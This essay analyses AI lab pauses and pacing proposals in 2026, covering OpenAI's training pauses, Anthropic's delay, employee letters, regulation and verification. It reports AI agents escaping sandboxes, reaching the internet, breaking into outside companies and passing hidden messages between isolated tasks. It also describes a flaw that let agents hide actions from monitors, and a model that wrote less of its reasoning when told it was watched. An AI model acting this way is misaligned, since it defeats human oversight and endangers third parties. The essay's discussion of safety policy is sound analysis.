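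OpenAI's first pause began after its agents broke out in July. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Its second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning and internal inference (running models inside the company) resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause applied to OpenAI's research environments, which *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from OpenAI, distinguishes from the settings where customers use its released models.

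Three days before that work resumed, OpenAI called off the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade of its flagship model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and the company needed to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could still use the model internally, so calling off the rollout may have had little effect on when it builds a stronger model.

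Anthropic's delay in November came at the earliest of the five stages. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

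Much of Anthropic's other work continued. The current Claude models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But techtrenches.dev describes this as a hold on only some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and notes that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

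### Whether the delay was real

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen a November start date before the company said it had moved the date, and outsiders may not see the run begin. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspects the pause is an ordinary gap between projects, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and may need the chips for the later stages of training anyway.

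There is some evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, even techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic moved a date. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible given how many people would have to know about it.

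None of this shows how much time Anthropic lost. Finding out would require seeing the original schedule, how the company used its chips before and during the pause, and what work replaced pretraining. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, could check all three. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Their findings on the delay would be much better evidence than another statement from the company.

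### Whether rivals slowed, followed or released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began and ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Anthropic must have been preparing the launch for weeks, so it wasn't taking advantage of OpenAI's trouble, but it didn't delay the launch either. It then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 exactly six weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The best models available to customers kept improving while OpenAI's next model remained unreleased.

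The labs slowed down at around the same time. As early as August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked half-paused, and compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the labs had no formal agreement. Without one, nothing stopped one lab from overtaking another, as the releases in September and November showed.

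Anthropic chose its delay by late October, within about five weeks of the start of OpenAI's second pause. Both companies, along with Google and Meta, had found their models taking unauthorised actions in tests, so shared alarm explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic following OpenAI's example.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that OpenAI's troubles had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay would. By a rough count, OpenAI's two pauses total only 25 days, against at least 42 for Anthropic, though they interrupted different kinds of work and so aren't strictly comparable. If OpenAI did lose about three and a half weeks, Anthropic's delay set it back only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI. In the toy model, OpenAI's lost weeks also lengthen the delay to the frontier if Anthropic was ahead by less than six weeks, but not if its lead was longer.

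In OpenAI's memo of the same day, as UA.News describes it, Altman and Brockman did not propose a matching delay. Earlier, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, Altman had said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Embedded evaluators are easier to copy than a pause because they require a lab to give up some secrecy and staff time rather than weeks of progress.

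Musk's response in September was more sceptical. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, pauses will mostly delay release, and outsiders will see less of what the labs have. Delaying release would protect the public from misuse for a while, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents inside a lab, and outsiders would know less about what was coming.

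### What a pause can buy besides delay

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is the best evidence that even a short pause can be useful. The company blocked internet access from its training environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sealed-off environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to send messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting training.

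Other companies benefited too. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, and that corrected versions of Brotli have since been released.

OpenAI could have done much of this testing without pausing training. But if it had continued, its most capable models would have been running in the same leaky environments while it looked for the leaks. The pause removed that risk and presumably gave the repairs top priority.

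The results still depend largely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, said on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

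Anthropic has used its extra time in ways that fit its stated reasons. UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is replacing outside software with its own. The value of any later pause depends heavily on how well the weights are protected, because the leading lab loses its lead if a thief can copy its model.

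Six weeks is more clearly enough time to repair networks than to make progress in alignment, where nobody knows how much work remains. Anthropic has kept the option to extend the delay, but it also decides what counts as satisfactory.

A pause can also weaken the claim, often made by executives, that competition and investors make restraint impossible. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and WPXI reports that they closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't mean that investors liked the delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed it and, as techtrenches.dev notes, funds tracking certain share indexes had to buy the stock that day. But the news didn't cause a collapse, which makes it harder for another chief executive to claim that the market would never tolerate a six-week delay.

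Some advocates of a pause want a much bolder demonstration, in which a leading lab would stop all capabilities work for three months, move everyone to safety work, let outsiders verify the pause, and publicly ask its rivals to join. Some rival leaders have said they would stop if others did, so they would have to keep their word or explain why they hadn't, and governments would find the warning hard to dismiss. Sceptics answer that a lab can do this only once and that the others probably wouldn't follow.

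If a lab with a seven-week lead paused for three months and its rivals didn't react, the pause would delay the frontier by seven weeks and leave the lab about six weeks behind. The plan therefore depends on persuading rivals to pause too. Events in 2026 offer modest support at best for that hope. Rivals praised restraint and copied one safety practice, but no lab announced a pause in response to another lab's.

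### What a pause costs, and when it is worth it

Anthropic's delay probably costs it little revenue at first, because the company kept selling the models it had. It would lose more later if customers left for a rival's better model before Anthropic released its next one. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, six weeks of computing costs Anthropic about $2 billion, but the chips can serve customers or run safety experiments during the delay.

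During a pause, researchers who want to work on the biggest training runs may leave for a lab that has one under way. Others may join or stay because the company was willing to wait, and Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. A lab that falls behind also has less to teach others about frontier models, and governments may consult it less. A pause of a few weeks would hardly reduce the lab's influence, but a pause of a year might.

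The main argument against a long pause is that another lab would take the lead, and the outcome could be worse. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves fast, and only 60% if somebody else does.

That is right if stopping alone means giving up first place for nothing. A pause that improves safeguards is a different bet. Suppose the lab will certainly get there first if it doesn't pause, and that pausing raises its own chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90%. Let p be the chance that a rival overtakes it as a result, and let the rival's chance of a good outcome be 60%. Pausing is the better choice if

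0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p > 0.8

which is true when p is below one third. The table shows how the limit changes with the other numbers.

| Good outcome if the lab pauses and stays first | Good outcome if a rival gets there first | Pausing is better if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 33% |
| 82% | 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |

The second row describes a pause that achieves little, so it is worth taking only if it hardly endangers the lab's lead. In the third row, the pause also prompts the rival to take more care, so the lab can accept a greater risk of falling behind. A lab that is three months ahead could pause for six weeks and stay within any of these risk limits, but a six-month pause would probably stay within only the last one.

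In the last row, the rival is exactly as safe as the lab was before it paused. Pausing is then the better choice even if the lab will almost certainly lose its place at the frontier. The case against a long pause therefore depends on the lab's belief that it is safer than its competitors, and a lab can easily be wrong about that. If Anthropic thinks a rival has a 60% chance of developing AI safely when the chance is actually 80%, it will reject pauses it should take.

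## Staff pressure, public advocacy and rules for every lab

A lab's executives decide whether it pauses, but staff and public advocates can change the consequences executives face for that decision. This pressure works only if it reaches someone who can start or stop a stage of development.

Staff have the most power when many of them act together, which makes it hard for anyone to start. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 engineers would refuse to work on a risky model, but only if at least 50 colleagues refused too. Nobody wants to go first, and because everyone stays quiet, each may think she is nearly alone. A public list of the 60 names could solve this without changing anyone's opinion, because it would make their views common knowledge.

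Executives of rival labs can be stuck in the same way. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, partly for this reason. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees gave the clearest display of staff power at a frontier lab when they defended their chief executive, Altman. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. The board agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November.

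So staff can overrule people who have formal control of a lab. But these employees had advantages that staff who want a slower pace will rarely have. Almost all of them agreed, and the board could meet their demand in a day. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, so nobody risked unemployment. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. An employee who campaigns for a slowdown, by contrast, is asking colleagues to put their shares at risk.

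The crisis probably wasn't a defeat for AI safety, though people often describe it as one. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Nobody had proposed a slowdown, so the staff weren't rejecting one.

Where people go when they leave also matters. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would presumably have built much the same models there. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. A resignation like his changes who does the work, and perhaps how carefully, but it won't slow frontier AI development much if a rival hires the person who left.

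A resignation can still have a large effect through the news coverage it gets. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026, thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic could replace his labour, but his warning spread far beyond the usual audience for AI warnings. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posted about it.

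### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause.

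No frontier lab announced such a pause, and Musk launched xAI within months. Altman and Amodei hadn't signed, so most of the people asking for the pause couldn't order one. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but offered no way to verify it, so a lab that stopped would have had to trust its rivals to stop too. Prominent critics of the AI industry also opposed the letter. According to The Indian Express, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others objected that it ignored the harm AI was already doing in favour of hypothetical future threats.

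The letter brought the idea of a pause into ordinary political debate, though GPT-4 might well have done that by itself. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, points out that three years later humans have not died out and US unemployment is only 4.3%. That is weak evidence against the letter, because its signatories were mainly worried about models stronger than any that existed in 2023.

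### What the employees asked for in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* made a much smaller request. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to pause. People with quite different views could sign it, because someone who thinks a slowdown would be wrong today can still want the tools for one to exist.

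One version of the letter lists 1,171 employees, and Fortune put the number at more than 1,200. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman isn't among the leading signatories, but according to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

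One chief executive signed the letter and a second company helped with the text, so staff and bosses were putting pressure on the government together. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what employees can achieve against the wishes of management.

It is also hard to separate the letter's influence from the effect of alarming events in the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI |
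| 10 June | Axios reports Amodei's call for government power to block dangerous models |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into outside companies |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| Second week of September | Coxon resigns, and Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
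| 30 November | Amodei, and then Altman and Brockman, publish new proposals |

The letter can't deserve all the credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered Anthropic's call for the option of a pause almost eight weeks before the letter appeared, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also came first. In an earlier essay, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called the same incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

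The comparison with 2023 supports the same conclusion. An open letter that year, which came without an incident, led no lab to pause, while the lab that paused in 2026 did so because of an incident. The employees' letter probably had more effect on what people felt able to propose than on the decision to pause. Amodei used its title for his own plan, and by the time he published, he knew that senior scientists at rival labs had already asked for the tools he wanted to use.

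Advocates seem to have had a similar role with the public. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites polling in which two thirds of Americans, across party lines, thought AI was moving too fast. Jasmine Sun, a writer who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, recalls that in mid-August people were mostly angry about data centres. By September they also feared agents nobody could control. Safety advocates had long debated whether to work with populists such as Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and some had begun to do so. Although they couldn't have planned the break-in, they had arguments and allies ready when it happened.

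The government hasn't given the signatories what they asked for. The closest measures are the accord, which covers companies' internal controls, and a hotline with China.

### Reducing the power of one holdout

A joint slowdown that needs every lab's consent is a spoiler case. With the error rate used in the earlier examples, five well-meaning labs would all approve a good plan only about 42% of the time. If four approvals were enough, the figure would rise to 82%, and a harmful plan would still pass only about 0.3% of the time.

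If four of five labs adopt a voluntary plan, the fifth remains free to carry on. As with one lab's pause, the four can delay the frontier only by their lead over the fifth lab, and they cannot delay it at all if the fifth is ahead. Labs that want to start without everyone therefore need the leading lab to join much more than they need those furthest behind.

Conditional commitments make it safer for a lab to join a pause. A lab can promise to pause if, say, any three of its four main rivals also do, so it never has to stop alone and no single rival has a veto. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), contains an older promise of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival fits that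 description, so rivals can't rely much on the promise.

Conditional commitments can also loosen safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. If several labs have a clause like this, one careless release allows all of them to relax their safeguards.

Felstead's list of ways labs could cooperate includes an agreement to pause if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. The labs could sign it before they knew which of them would cross a threshold first, and so whom the rule would hurt. That should make it easier to agree on than a pause that starts today, when everybody knows who is ahead.

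A law doesn't need the labs' consent. Amodei wrote in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes and attacks. However, either house of Congress can still block a US law, and so can the president unless two-thirds of each house vote to override the veto.

Both laws and agreements depend on somebody being able to catch cheats. If a lab would gain G by breaking the rule and expects to get caught with probability q, it has a selfish reason to comply only when

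q × penalty > G

If a forbidden training run is worth $500 million to a lab and inspectors have an even chance of finding it, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter the lab. If they have a 90% chance, about $556 million is enough. If they have almost no chance, hardly any fine is big enough.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's September plan has three steps. The first, which Anthropic adopted on its own, is for each lab to admit embedded evaluators. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

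In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

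In November Amodei turned much of this into an outline for a US law with five principles:

1. Labs assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models.
3. Every frontier lab has to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A lab waits at least 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
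5. The government holds back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle would let the government act on test results by blocking a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Testers don't have that power now. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the people who tested it had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

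The fourth principle, the most specific, is to wait between finishing a model and using it for research. UA.News reports that Amodei compares this wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each new model helps to build the next one faster, the wait weakens that loop, while the lab's researchers can carry on with the previous model.

For that reason, the wait has less effect than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In the median result, full automation of AI research came about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work came about three and a half to five months later. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, stresses that these figures are very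 uncertain. The estimate is also generous, since Amodei's wait applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, if it lasted throughout this period, would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland is less critical, partly because the company gets practice at a technique it may need later.

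Lifland disagrees more seriously with the fifth principle. He would rather limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research than block individual models until their developers show they are safe. Amodei mentions both methods and prefers blocking individual models. A limit on computing power would slow the whole field even if nobody had spotted a particular danger, which is an advantage while tests are unreliable, but it would also slow harmless research.

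### What Altman and Brockman propose

Altman and Brockman raise a different worry in OpenAI's memo of the same day, arguing that even an AI with perfectly good values could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposed limits would loosen over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still see and understand what a model is doing.

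OpenAI wants to measure capability largely by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric average of those probabilities)

A model that gives the right word a one-in-four chance on average has a perplexity of 4. If that improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive.

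Perplexity is a convenient measure with large gaps. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has acknowledged that labs' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. Caputo saw the same problem in laws that count only pretraining computation. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which should help, but it hasn't said how much weight it would give each.

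Monitorability is a sensible and timely first test. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra's testers found that the model identified about half of its tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it somebody was reading. If a model may be behaving well only because it is being tested, a developer can't easily show that its safeguards are adequate.

Both plans would let a lab build stronger models once it had shown that its safeguards were good enough, and Amodei welcomes perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The plans differ mainly in who would enforce them.

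| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and a government agency | The labs, through shared standards |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What happens to a lab that breaks them | The government can block training, internal use or release | Not stated |
| Figures given so far | An initial wait of 60 to 90 days | None |

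OpenAI's silence about government is odd because the company said in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. OpenAI may still hold that view, since Altman called the November plan a high-level idea, and in September he welcomed a federal framework while saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Amodei also wants labs to set voluntary standards while Congress works on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a voluntary standard with no checks or penalties wouldn't restrain the lab most likely to ignore it.

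### What binds the labs now

Some rules already have legal force, though none sets how fast labs may develop AI. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq reported would take effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Felstead notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report incidents.

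The duties in California and New York make it harder to hide an accident, and the whistleblower protections should help staff inform outsiders. But the fines are tiny compared with the sums at stake. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first six months of 2026.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more of what happens inside a lab but has no legal force. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord.

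| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

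If the companies keep to these dates, each will have an auditor within a month of the meeting, far sooner than Congress could have required one. But none of the milestones requires a lab to delay a model, and each company hires its own auditor.

An executive order from early June is also voluntary. It lets developers give federal agencies confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project says supporters of market-led development were pleased that officials had cut the period from 90 days. The government's firmest action in 2026 was still to use export controls to hold back Anthropic's models for several weeks in the summer, which shows that it can stop a release.

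Countries have agreed on even less with each other. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

### Cartels and capture

When competitors agree to produce less, antitrust law normally treats them as a cartel, and a joint pause by AI labs could look similar. Felstead examines this risk along with others, such as labs dividing up the market or sharing sensitive commercial information. He argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage labs from cooperating even if they would win. US regulators had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and Anthropic asked that year for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows.

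Altman is right that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to do what a lab can do by itself, such as admitting evaluators or publishing its perplexity. His reply is less reassuring about an agreed limit on training. Felstead suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour, a protected category of cooperation, or that regulators could say in advance what they will permit. A law that orders each lab to slow down avoids most of the antitrust problem, because the labs don't have to agree with one another.

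The American Conservative objects on economic grounds that pacing would turn today's leaders into a cartel and shut out newcomers. This is partly right, because if every lab slows equally, the leaders, including Anthropic, stay ahead. But rules can exempt small companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties, and a startup that can't afford to train a frontier model loses little from a limit on training them.

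The charge of capture is more convincing when it concerns the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it. Bank supervisors don't depend on the bank's goodwill, so Amodei's analogy fits only if someone other than the lab picks the evaluators. A government agency could assign them and pay them from a fee on all the labs.

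Critics also point to a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. UA.News, citing Semafor, says that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, because capture tends to happen in private over years, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. The leak supports both sides, since a leading lab was promoting its own bill and publicity made it promise changes.

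In his November essay, Amodei takes the less self-serving side of that dispute. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

The floor has a drawback that neither of them dwells on. A lab that sells one model nationwide will often have to satisfy the strictest state, so the most worried of fifty legislatures can decide for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse among regulators, and it would lead to too many rules. The danger seems small for now, because state laws mainly require plans and reports. It would grow if states began to block models, and a narrow federal rule about who may block them would then make sense.

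### Whether anyone could check

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in the ChinaTalk discussion that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a rule that applies at a certain level of capability will lead to constant disputes about whether a model has reached it. Lifland also expects disputes over which models to block, because risk assessment is poor, but he still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies assessing their own products.

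Amodei's waiting period needs less measurement. An evaluator with access to a lab's computers could look up when a model finished training and which teams used it afterwards. The exemption for safety work is harder to apply. techtrenches.dev complains that in Anthropic's 14-day version, the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. Much research is both, as training from human feedback has shown, so evaluators would need the authority to decide which work is exempt.

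Verification between countries is harder because states would have to let rivals inspect their most valuable technology. The Internet Governance Project expects them to refuse. It adds that even reliable detection wouldn't be enough, since nobody could force a large country to comply. Nobody can enforce any arms control treaty between great powers either, yet some have worked for years because each side preferred the treaty to an unlimited race. It is much less certain that governments will come to prefer a treaty on AI.

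### China and the White House

How much Chinese competition matters depends on the length of the slowdown. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would set American labs back two to five months. The American lead, as Amodei describes it, would cover most or all of that delay, particularly if export controls and better protection against theft slow China down as well. Competition is therefore a fairly weak objection to Amodei's waiting period.

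It is a strong objection to a long slowdown by the US alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a deal, which is the opposite of what most people who raise the subject conclude. He would resume only if China was clearly determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

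China's first public reactions weren't encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This isn't surprising, since Amodei asks in the same plan for both cooperation and tighter limits on chip sales to China. These limits protect the lead that makes an American slowdown feasible, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer.

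The most immediate obstacle is President Trump. Alberto reports that he rejected the call for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has accepted auditors, voluntary testing and a hotline, but it has shown no interest in limiting the speed of AI development. Supporters of a binding federal law would have to change his mind, win two thirds of both houses to override a veto, or wait until he leaves office in January 2029. In the meantime, states can pass laws and labs can make commitments to one another without his approval.
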